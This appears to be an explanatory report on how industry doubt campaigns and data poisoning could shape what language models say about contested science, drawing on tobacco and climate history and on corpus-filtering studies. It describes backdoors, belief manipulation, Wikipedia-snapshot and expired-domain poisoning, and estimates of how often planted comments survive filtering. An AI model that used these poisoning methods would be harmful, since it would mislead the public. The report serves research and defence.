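# Could organised doubt campaigns shape what AI models learn about contested science?

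## How language models learn what they say about disputed science

A doubt campaign is an organised, funded effort to make a scientific finding look less certain than the evidence warrants, usually with its sponsor hidden. Tobacco companies ran the best-known one, disputing for decades that smoking causes disease, and fossil fuel and chemical companies ran others. Such campaigns work largely by publishing research papers, reports, press releases and opinion pieces, and much of that text is now on the web or in the scientific literature.

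Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn from the web and the scientific literature. A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given piece of text. Its answer to a question about cigarettes or pesticides is not written in advance by its developer, but comes from patterns in the text it was trained on, from later training that shapes how it replies, and often from pages the chatbot looks up on the spot. Anyone who can add to the text a model learns from or looks up has some chance of changing its answers, including those about contested science. A question is contested if it is in public dispute, whether because the evidence is divided or because somebody paid for the dispute.

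### Where outside text gets in

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer assembles a training corpus, the body of text from which the model will learn. At each step the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in that text, and the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or false. The model becomes more likely to repeat a claim that recurs across many pages, regardless of who wrote it. The corpus is also too large for anyone to read in full. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to build many training corpora, and pages that Anthropic's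 own crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026.

In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and answers in a particular way. Outsiders have less opportunity to influence this material because developers often check it by hand, whereas a pretraining corpus is too large to verify, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Some outside text still gets in. Anthropic lists third-party datasets, conversations that users agreed to share or sent in as feedback, and synthetic text written by other models. Anthropic also has Claude write training examples from a document of principles it calls a constitution. If a model picked up a slant on some question in pretraining, it could pass that slant on through the examples it writes, though that is conjecture.

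Retrieval happens after training. The chatbot runs a search, fetches web pages or documents, and adds their text to the user's question before writing its answer. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a page or document affects only the answers for which the chatbot fetches it.

A developer can immediately stop a chatbot from retrieving a website by blocking its address. Text already trained into the weights is harder to remove. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of web archives by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, says the lab knows of only one fix, a full and very expensive retraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) says more cautiously that a remedy may require training from scratch. That caution seems right, because partial remedies exist. In the paper's experiments, post-training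 on clean examples reduced the effect of poisoned pretraining text, especially in larger models. Bad post-training data is cheaper to fix, since the developer can return to the pretrained model, remove the bad examples and repeat only the later stage. A developer who knows of a specific error can also correct it in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about an export-controls affair too recent for the model's training data. Such a notice works immediately, but someone has to spot the gap first.

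Without such a repair, an effect learned in training lasts as long as the model stays in service, and it can return in the successor if the same pages are in the next training corpus. New text can also reach a model quickly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so about three months separated the newest web text from the finished product.

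### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Data poisoning means placing text or data where a model will learn from it or read it, in order to change its behaviour. (Security researchers often keep the term for training data alone.)

A backdoor is a behaviour, learned from poisoned training data, that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a harmless example, a model that writes in English but switches to German after the trigger.

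Belief manipulation changes a model's ordinary answers to a question for everyone who asks, without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues seeded a pretraining corpus with dialogues asserting that California is larger than Texas. When they asked the finished chatbot about this, it denied that Texas was larger and gave false areas for both states. They also tried this with product comparisons, such as HP printers against Epson printers.

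Anyone hoping to sway the public would want belief manipulation rather than a backdoor, since ordinary users do not type trigger phrases. A manipulated belief is visible to every user but hard to recognise because it reads like any other answer, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until the trigger appears and then usually produces bizarre behaviour. Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to let the poisoned training text through because it is ordinary English prose.

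Researchers have not settled on how to classify belief manipulation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* lists it among backdoor attacks, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a separate category. The distinction matters because the best-known result on how few documents an attacker needs comes from backdoor attacks, and it does not show that equally few could change a model's ordinary answer on a well-covered subject.

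### False balance as the measure of success

In the Texas example, a wrong answer replaces a right one. A doubt campaign only has to make a question seem open, because the public and regulators have a reason to wait if they think scientists are still arguing. A successful campaign may therefore produce false balance in a chatbot, which Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, describes as treating an established finding and its fringe rejection as about equally credible.

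Suppose a user asks whether smoking causes lung cancer. A plain answer, invented for illustration, might run:

> Yes. Smoking is the leading cause of lung cancer. The risk rises with how much and how long a person smokes, and it falls after they quit.

A falsely balanced answer, also invented, might run:

> Many studies have found an association between smoking and lung cancer, and health authorities regard smoking as a major risk factor. However, most smokers never develop the disease, and some people who have never smoked do. Genetics, radon and air pollution also contribute. The relationship is complex, and research continues.

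Every statement in the falsely balanced answer is true. Most smokers do not get lung cancer, and radon does cause it. But the answer is misleading because it uses "association" instead of "cause", gives the exceptions more space than the evidence, and leaves the question open in its last sentence. A reader with no prior view could easily conclude that experts disagree.

A falsely balanced answer about smoking would break rules that both OpenAI and Anthropic have published. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) instructs the company's models to give positions attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them, and to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, and it treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy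 as a breach of honesty.

But the same documents also ask for several perspectives on some questions. The constitution asks for them where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and the model has to judge whether it is lacking from the text it was trained on or retrieves. If a campaign has filled the record on some chemical with apparent dissent, a model that follows the proportionality rule may give that dissent more space. This hardly matters for smoking, because the evidence against cigarettes far outweighs everything else. The rule is weakest in a data void, a question on which few reliable pages exist, because a single determined publisher can supply much of what there is to find.

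### Why the difference is hard to score

A fact-checker who marks sentences true or false will pass a falsely balanced answer. The usual measure in poisoning experiments doesn't suit such an answer either. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring HP printers than to the matching sentence favouring Epson. That works for a choice between two names, but a shift from "causes" to "many studies have found an association" offers no such matched pair to compare.

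An alternative is to count hedges, the words and phrases that signal uncertainty, but hedging is often correct. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an automated test that counts hedges and disclaimers on controversial and settled topics. Part of the test looks for disputed claims that a model states without hedging, in suggested areas such as artificial sweeteners and seed oils. Somebody has to decide beforehand which claims are disputed. If a paid campaign had manufactured the dispute, a test built this way would mark a model down for answering without a hedge.

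Hedging is also a poor guide to error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2 per cent. Hedging scored 0.56 as a way of telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The study was not designed to measure manufactured doubt, so the evidence is only indirect, but it gives little reason to trust a simple count of hedges.

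Another option is to have a second model judge how much an answer hedges. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has the judge consider opposing arguments, caveats and statements of uncertainty, and score the answer from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (so much hedging that the reader can hardly find a position). The falsely balanced answer on smoking would probably score a 3 or a 4, and so would a good answer to a question that really is open, because the scale doesn't measure how much an answer should hedge.

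Cheon addressed the problem more directly by testing only subjects with a firm consensus (climate change, vaccine safety and evolution) and varying how sceptical the user sounded. A judge graded the answers of three small open models from 0 to 3 for false balance. The grades were close to 0 and barely changed with the user's scepticism. Cheon therefore used two more sensitive measures. One was the rate of phrases that assert the consensus, hedge it or set up two sides, and the other was a forced choice in which a judge picked the firmer of two answers to the same question. These measures detected a shift towards firmer answers for sceptical users, the opposite of what worries about flattering chatbots would predict. Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as much consensus-asserting language on climate with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one, and the judge found the answer to the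 sceptic firmer in 63.6 per cent of pairs.

Averaging also hid changes in Llama's answers over five turns of mounting pressure on climate. Its overall firmness fell by only 0.09 points, but firmness fell by 0.38 on statements of fact and rose by 0.50 on rebuttals of myths. Cheon changed only the user's words and not the training data, so the study cannot show how training on a campaign's text would affect a model. It does suggest that researchers using a coarse scale and a single average could miss such an effect.

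To attribute a model's hedged answer to a doubt campaign, researchers need to know how the model would have answered without the campaign's text in its training data. In experiments, they find out by training an otherwise identical model without the planted text. Outsiders have no such model to compare with a commercial chatbot.

### Leftover text and planted text

Campaign text can end up in a model's training data without anyone having intended it to. Much of what industry doubt campaigns published predates chatbots and was written for newspaper readers, regulators and juries. Data poisoning in the strict sense requires an intention to change the model, so learning from this older text doesn't count, even if the resulting answer is the same. Graf and colleagues make a similar distinction based on audience. Information campaigns try to reach people, whereas someone trying to reach crawlers,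 the programs that collect web pages, may choose different sites and wording.

DFRLab judges that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in enormous volume, is almost certainly an attempt to shape what language models say. The lab also tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, on a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated a falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Given the opening sentence, the model completed the article almost word for word. The researchers could not test the Pravda sites in the same way because most of that material appeared after the model's training data ended, so the clearer evidence of uptake comes from a conventional news article.

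Defenders may be able to detect text mass-produced for crawlers because it is repeated across many sites. An old journal article with an undisclosed sponsor lacks that sign, and journals are the kind of source a developer is likely to want for training.

### From publication to answer

Campaign text, old or new, has to go through the same steps to affect a model's answers. Someone publishes it, and a crawler has to find the page and capture the text. Filters then remove duplicates, unwanted languages and pages that fail the quality filter, a rule or classifier that selects pages good enough to train on. The developer trains the model on what remains, and post-training may weaken what the model learned in pretraining. Finally, a user has to ask a question whose answer the text affects.

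Graf and colleagues model the inclusion rate, the share of attempted placements that end up in the final corpus, as the product of three probabilities: that an outsider can place text on a page, that the crawler captures it, and that the filters keep it. A low probability at any stage lowers the overall rate. Evidence about one stage does not establish what happens at the next. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, in Common Crawl, but could not get the Meta model to reproduce any of the material. Retrieval is a shorter route, since a published page can appear in an answer after a single search, without any training.

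## What industry doubt campaigns spent, published and concealed

Lawsuits, leaks and tax filings have revealed much of what companies spent on doubt campaigns and whose names they used. The names matter because a developer has to recognise a campaign's text before discounting it.

### Tobacco's forty-year open question

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to agree on a joint response to public alarm about smoking. On 4 January 1954 the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in newspapers nationwide. In it they denied that cigarettes were a proven cause of lung cancer and promised to pay for objective research. They had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke. They went on calling the question open for more than forty years, according to *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a 2010 Department of Justice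 brief summarising a federal court's findings against the industry.

To handle the research, the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 with John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill convinced the chief executives that supporting science was better than shunning it, because their money could amplify the scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease. The sugar industry had set up a similar research body in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director.

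Over four decades, the committee and its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, funded roughly $300 million of research. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore note in *The Science for Profit Model* (2021) that when independent scientists began to link smoking with cancer, the industry paid for work on other possible causes, including hormones and "nervous tension". Even a sound study of hormones could help the companies by adding to the list of things that might cause cancer, much as mentioning radon and air pollution does in a falsely balanced answer about smoking.

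Company lawyers decided where part of the money went. Through the Council and a set of "Lawyers' Special Accounts", they directed research programmes they expected to give favourable results. According to the Department of Justice brief, the companies then cited the findings as the work of disinterested scientists without mentioning who had paid. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses leaked company papers to examine how lawyers helped choose the projects and how the industry used the results to influence policy.

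The companies spent more on publicity than on research. They paid over $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, which represented them publicly for four decades. Its staff issued press releases, advertisements, brochures and pamphlets denying that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive. Together the research and the Institute cost an average of more than $22 million a year, when a dollar bought much more than it does now.

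The industry's most famous phrase, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 advertising proposal by someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, who described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a means of establishing a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* names Robert A. Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, as the author, but only as an educated guess. The proposal was to add text about smoking and disease to cigarette advertisements, and the company developed such advertisements for its KOOL brand and tested them on focus groups.

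The memo by itself shows what one company's marketing staff intended, but other documents tie the same aim to more senior people and to the wider industry. A senior Philip Morris executive explained that describing the harms of smoking as an open question would give smokers "a psychological crutch" for continuing. British American Tobacco acknowledged internally that an international committee of tobacco companies existed to put up "a smoke screen" and cast doubt on research linking smoking with disease.

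### What the racketeering judgment established

Much of the scholarship on these documents comes from tobacco-control researchers, who are not neutral about the industry. The 2006 racketeering judgment carries extra weight because the companies had every opportunity to contest the evidence. The US government sued them in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury for nine months and admitted nearly 14,000 exhibits.

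In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Kessler found that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. The companies appealed on legal grounds but did not challenge her more than 4,000 findings of fact. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009) upheld the manufacturers' liability, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

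The appeal judges also held that a half-truth can be fraud if the speaker means it to create a false belief. A court can apply that test by comparing a company's public statements with its private papers, but a developer filtering a training corpus usually has only the public statements.

A document's date also matters. According to Kessler, the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but scientists reached a consensus only with the 1964 US Surgeon General's report. An industry newsletter that called the question open in 1957 was therefore closer to the science of its day than one that did so in 1975. If a scanned copy is missing its date, neither a reader nor a model can tell which it is.

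### What climate groups received

Fossil fuel companies later adopted a similar aim. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, the researcher Geoffrey Supran quoted a 1988–89 Exxon plan to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science and a 1991 strategy by coal and electricity companies to "Reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

The money behind climate doubt is harder to add up than tobacco's because much of it goes to think tanks and advocacy groups that also do other things. In 2014 the sociologist Robert Brulle published a study of 91 American organisations that he classed as a "climate change counter-movement", meaning they work to obstruct action on climate change. Their total income was just over $900 million a year. Brulle could trace $558 million in grants from 140 foundations between 2003 and 2010, less than a tenth of the organisations' income over the period.

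*Obstructing action* (Brulle, Hall and colleagues, 2021) extended the count to 128 organisations and the years 2003 to 2018. Contributions averaged $616 million a year, and 74 per cent of the money came from sources the researchers could not identify. Part of the rest came through donor-advised funds, which keep the original donors anonymous and supplied 18 per cent of foundation grants in 2018.

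Both income totals are upper limits on what the groups spent on climate. The three largest recipients of grants were the American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Hoover Institution, which also work on taxes, defence and many other issues. To estimate the climate share, Brulle and colleagues downloaded the groups' websites and used software to sort the documents by topic, based on the words in them. They assumed that a group with a tenth of its documents on climate or energy also spent a tenth of its budget on those topics. They estimated that the groups spent about $36 million a year on climate, with a peak of $57 million in 2012.

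That figure is more useful than the $616 million, but it is rough. A web page on climate may cost more or less to produce than one on taxes, and the software identified each document's subject but not whether it cast doubt on anything. The study also left out trade associations such as the American Petroleum Institute, so it does not measure the fossil fuel industry's total spending.

The researchers downloaded more than 615,000 documents from such groups' public websites, which a crawler could also visit. Among the biggest-spending organisations, about 8 per cent of documents in an average year dealt with climate or energy. If that share held for the whole collection, around 50,000 documents would cover those subjects. An unknown number of them would dispute the science, and others would cover topics such as fuel prices or pipelines.

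### The petroleum institute's 1998 plan

The leaked draft *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (1998) shows what its contributors expected a climate campaign to cost. Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute circulated it in April that year, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases. The contributors included staff of Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, an electric utility, and members of several think tanks and advocacy groups. One was Steve Milloy of The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which was set up with Philip Morris's backing.

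The planners wrote that they would have achieved victory when average citizens "'understand' (recognize) uncertainties in climate science" and when media coverage showed "balance", which in practice meant false balance. They proposed to measure progress with opinion polls and the percentage of media articles that raised questions about climate science. They had reason to think this would work, because 58 per cent of the 1,100 "informed Americans" in a survey said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted a long-term human effect on the climate.

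The draft budget had three main parts:

- $600,000, plus the cost of advertising, for a media programme. It included opinion columns and letters by scientists, information kits with peer-reviewed papers, and the recruitment and training of five scientists without a long public record in the climate debate.
- $5 million over at least two years for a "Global Climate Science Data Center", a non-profit foundation with a website, a board of up to 20 scientists and grants for advocacy.
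- $300,000 for briefings of politicians and materials for schools.

The planners needed $2 million of this by November 1998. The draft does not show that anyone provided the money, so it is evidence of intentions and prices but little evidence of results. The data center would have been a "one-stop resource" for Congress and journalists. Today a website of that kind would also be available to web crawlers and to chatbots that search for information on the subject.

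### What each tactic leaves on the record

Legg and colleagues, of the University of Bath, compiled the fullest catalogue of these tactics. They reviewed 68 publications about eight industries and sorted the behaviour into five broad strategies, which they divided into 19 narrower ones and 64 specific tactics. They found evidence of all 19 narrower strategies for tobacco, 18 for chemicals and manufacturing, 17 for fossil fuels and 10 for gambling. The lower numbers may only mean that fewer people have investigated those industries. We also cannot infer from a catalogue of known cases how often companies used a tactic or how well it worked.

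Some tactics shape the evidence itself. One trial of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names, so one result could look like several. Companies also suppress results. When a scientist's experiments on nicotine addiction in rats went badly for Philip Morris, the company ordered the scientist to close the laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish.

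Other tactics change how people read evidence that a company cannot suppress. Epidemiologists often report a relative risk, which compares how often a disease occurs in exposed and unexposed people. For second-hand smoke it is about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, meaning that exposed people get these diseases roughly 20 to 30 per cent more often. The tobacco industry promoted a rule rejecting any relative risk of 2 or less, which would have dismissed the case against second-hand smoke. The rule sounds like ordinary scientific caution because error can more easily produce a small relative risk than a large one.

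Philip Morris spread this idea of rigour through seminars on "Good Epidemiology Practices" that appeared independent. *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy* (2001), from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reported that the company was connected to all of the seminars, which took place in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* reported that the tobacco industry also joined the American Petroleum Institute and other business groups in seeking laws on how officials evaluate research before using it to support a policy.

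Companies sometimes obtain the data behind an unwelcome study and reanalyse them. Industry-funded scientists at a consulting firm reanalysed a study linking lung cancer to beryllium, a metal used in weapons. After they changed some parameters, the increase in lung cancer was no longer statistically significant, and the beryllium industry cited their reanalysis to dispute the independent evidence.

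Landman and Glantz describe how the tobacco industry also attacked researchers, suing them and trying to cut off their funding, often through friendly politicians and front groups. Their main example is Stanton Glantz himself, so the account is partly first-hand, though they base it on the industry's internal documents.

Companies hire or create other organisations to spread their message further. Coca-Cola set up the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, whose statements on nutrition looked like those of an impartial scientific body. The chemical industry hired Hill & Knowlton to defend dioxin, a toxic by-product of manufacturing, and the firm arranged more than 400 media interviews in five months.

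British American Tobacco ghostwrote reports on tobacco advertising bans that appeared under the names of the International Advertising Association and an academic, J. J. Boddewyn. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* found that the reports, published in 1983 and 1986, did not disclose Boddewyn's links to the industry. In another case, an internal Philip Morris memo contains a request for $6,000 to have Boddewyn write a report of 25 to 50 pages, a very small sum compared with the Tobacco Institute's budgets.

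The table sets out the text that each tactic leaves behind. Its last column generalises from documented cases, and there are exceptions.

| Tactic | Text it leaves | Name on the text | Can a reader see the sponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research on other causes | Journal papers | Outside scientists | Only if the paper has a funding note |
| Publishing one result repeatedly | Several papers, conference proceedings | Different authors each time | Rarely |
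| Ghostwriting | Reports, journal papers | An academic or a respected association | No |
| Reanalysing unwelcome data | Papers with a weaker or null result | Scientists at a consulting firm | Only if the paper has a funding note |
| Promoting stricter standards of proof | Guidelines, seminar papers | Apparently independent organisers | No, in Philip Morris's seminars |
| Attacking studies and researchers | Critiques, letters, complaints | Trade associations, front groups, politicians | Yes for a trade association, seldom for the others |
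| Speaking through front groups and think tanks | Position papers, fact sheets, school materials | The group | Seldom |
| Placing material in the media | Opinion columns, interviews, news stories | Recruited scientists, journalists | Seldom |
| Advertising and issuing press releases | Advertisements, pamphlets, statements | A company or trade association | Usually |
| Lobbying regulators | Submissions, testimony, cost estimates | Companies and business coalitions | Often, though a coalition's name may hide its members |
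| Suppressing research | None | Nobody | There is nothing to read |

A developer could remove much of the openly sponsored text by filtering out company and trade association websites. This would miss the journal papers, which are published alongside work that developers want to keep. Groups that share a funder are a separate problem, because pretraining has no step that treats them as one source, as a reader who knew about the funding could.

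If a company prevents a study from being published, every model trained on the public record learns from a literature slightly more favourable to the company. Better filtering of the training data cannot restore the missing study.

### How long the concealment lasted

The tobacco industry put its name on its first research body, although the successor's name dropped the word "Industry". The companies hid their knowledge of the dangers, their lawyers' role and their support for some other organisations. They designed the Center for Indoor Air Research to hide their involvement, and its influential papers on second-hand smoke did not disclose the connection. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco also funded Indoor Air International, which presented itself as a learned society. The law firm Covington & Burling ran it and handled all the billing so that no payment could be traced directly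 to the industry.

Most of this stayed private for decades. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote an internal memo assessing the damage that the coming Surgeon General's report might do. The memo indicates that top executives already knew smoking was dangerous, according to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. Merrell Williams, who worked for one of the company's law firms, took a copy of it and other papers. In 1994, 40 years after the Frank Statement, someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set of them to Glantz at UCSF.

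Glantz gave the papers to the university library. Brown & Williamson sued to have them removed and lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of papers based on the leak, introduced by *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Litigation then made far more documents public than the leak had. The library now holds 14 million documents created by tobacco companies.

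The tobacco companies resisted disclosure even in court. Judge Kessler found that they had destroyed documents over the years. The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that she fined Philip Morris $2.75 million in 2004 because eleven of its executives and officers had violated an order to preserve evidence.

Other secrets came out sooner. The petroleum institute's plan became public within weeks, and by 27 April 1998 a member of Congress was quoting it in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1998). People from about a dozen organisations had worked on the draft, which perhaps made a leak more likely. Boddewyn acknowledged some industry work in 1989, six years after the first of the two undisclosed reports, but researchers found the fuller record of payments only by searching the tobacco archive. Litigation later exposed a company's hidden part in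 writing papers on the weedkiller glyphosate.

In each of these cases the proof came from a leak, a lawsuit or an admission. Close reading of the published text might have raised suspicions, but it could not have shown who paid for it. A model trained before the disclosure would have had no direct evidence of the sponsor. One trained afterwards could also learn from the court rulings and the archive. This probably helps on smoking, because so much has been written about the campaign. It helps less with an individual paper, because the disclosure usually appears in a different document and the paper may still circulate without a correction.

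The tobacco industry remained involved in science after its concealment was exposed. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that a 1998 settlement with American states dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, and that the 2006 judgment barred the companies from re-creating them. Philip Morris International later funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Outsiders knew about this funding, but the foundation still claimed to meet proposed standards for tobacco-funded research, a claim that *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* calls disingenuous. A funding note would show a reader who paid for such work, but not how independent it was.

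The source of most of the climate groups' money is still hidden. Some of the unidentified 74 per cent may have come from small donors with no connection to industry. Brulle and colleagues could not find out, because American tax rules do not require the groups to name their donors publicly.

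## How a web page reaches a training corpus, and how often it is dropped

A text, whoever paid for it, can change a model's weights only if it gets into a training corpus, and most of what crawlers collect does not. Commercial developers rarely say how they select pages, so the best evidence comes from open projects that publish their methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), one of the most detailed accounts, describes a group of open models linked to the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, and their corpus, Dolma 3. That corpus consists mostly of web pages from Common Crawl.

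### What crawlers collect

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Crawlers can ignore the request, but the major AI crawlers generally respect it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable with 710 that it rates unreliable. Among sites with a robots.txt file in May 2025, 48.3 per cent of the reputable ones barred Common Crawl's crawler, against 3.1 per cent of the unreliable ones. The share of reputable sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent in May 2025.

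If that trend continues, the ratio of good journalism to misinformation in public crawls will fall. The study covers news sites, so it doesn't show whether journals and think tanks differ in the same way. Some sites also block crawlers regardless of what their robots.txt says, and the gap between the two groups was smaller here. About a quarter of each group blocked requests that identified themselves as coming from ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler.

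Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it and does not run the page's scripts, the small programs that many modern sites use to load their content. If the text appears only after a script has run, the archived copy lacks it. Extraction software then strips out menus, code and other clutter, leaving plain text. This step also removes images, including any oil company logo that a human visitor might notice at the top of a report.

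### What the filters discard

The table follows the web pages in Dolma 3 from extraction to the final training mix.

| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Menus, code, images | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | Very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, spam sites, pages not in English | 38.7 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
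| Near-duplicate removal | Pages that differ only slightly | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated-passage removal | Standard text that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality ranking and topic mixing | Low-scoring pages, and some pages on over-represented topics | 3.15 billion |

Only about 1.2 per cent of the 252.6 billion documents reached the final mix. The loss of distinct pages was much smaller, because the documents came from 104 crawls over more than a decade, and a page that Common Crawl fetched 20 times counts as 20 documents. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes the cleaning of 26 crawls of the German academic web, reports that only 111 million of the 786 million texts extracted from web pages were unique.

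The filtering rules are crude. In Dolma 3, length limits removed 40 per cent of the documents, tests for too many symbols or too few letters removed 22 per cent, and a test for repetition within a page removed 12.5 per cent. A blocklist of web addresses removed less than 1 per cent. The blocklist covers spam and pornography, so a site that publishes misleading science would normally pass it. The computing for this stage cost only about $11,300.

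The language filter removed 2.4 per cent of the documents, partly because it ran after most of the rules. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an earlier pipeline that checked the language near the start and discarded about half of its documents at that step. The share that any one step removes depends heavily on what earlier steps have removed.

Deduplication works against anyone who publishes the same text many times. The software removes identical copies, then near-copies, such as an article that appears on several sites under different headers, and keeps the latest version. A press release that a hundred websites reprint may end up in the corpus only once. But the software compares wording, not content. If the six journal articles that reported one trial of Risperdal were worded differently enough, the software would keep all six, and the model would learn from them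 as separate studies.

The quality filter comes last. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to distinguish good text from ordinary web pages. The examples of good text were mostly conversations with chatbots and answers from a forum where people explain things simply. The classifier scores a page by how closely it resembles these examples. The team then ranked the pages by score within each of 24 topics, such as health or politics. In one example from the paper, the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of pages are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times in the training data. A high-scoring page can therefore have several times the influence of one that barely passes.

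The score doesn't depend directly on whether a page is true or who paid for it. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus in the same series, states in a footnote that "quality filter" doesn't properly describe such filtering.

### Tampering with sources that developers already use

Early research on data poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could make such changes, and found two ways to do it.

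Makers of large image collections often publish a list of links and leave users to download the pictures. Some of the linked domains later expire, and whoever buys them controls what users download from them. For $60, someone could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections.

The second concerns Wikipedia. Its editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but training corpora rely on periodic snapshots, and a false edit present when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5 per cent of English articles this way, without accounting for defences such as limits on how fast one person can edit. Most of the other language editions they examined were more vulnerable.

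Carlini and colleagues did not poison any dataset, and they found no evidence that anyone else had used the expired domains to do so. After they reported the problem, six image collections added digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed. Common Crawl is harder to protect because legitimate pages change all the time and there is no trusted original to compare them with.

A doubt campaign would need neither method, since it can publish on its own websites and in journals. The Wikipedia estimate covers only the raw snapshot, before any filtering.

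### The HALFLIFE estimate for public comments

Graf and colleagues also covered the filtering in an analysis called HALFLIFE, which quantifies the three probabilities behind the inclusion rate. They applied it to reader comments on web pages.

They took 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software. The planted text survived 71.9 per cent of the time. Then they applied the Dolma 3 filters. The rules kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1 per cent of what remained. Deduplication made no difference. The chance of surviving all the filters was therefore:

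0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 per cent

The full estimate is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

On this estimate, about one crawled page in 750 would both accept a comment and carry it into the corpus. Most pages fail because they have no comments. Among pages with comments, the rate is about 4 per cent. The filters keep or drop whole pages, so a comment's survival depends largely on the page around it. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2 per cent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones.

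Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent of documents. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents left after filtering, while the 0.13 per cent is a success rate per crawled page. Someone would have to try every page in Common Crawl to reach that share. Counting documents also overstates how much text the comments would add, because most Wikipedia articles are much longer than a 37-word comment.

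A real campaign would probably have a lower success rate. In a larger sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. If only those pages counted and the other rates stayed the same, the estimate would fall to about 0.03 per cent, less than half of Wikipedia's share. The researchers avoided posting on live websites because that could have harmed users, so their simulation also leaves out spam protection and moderators who delete comments.

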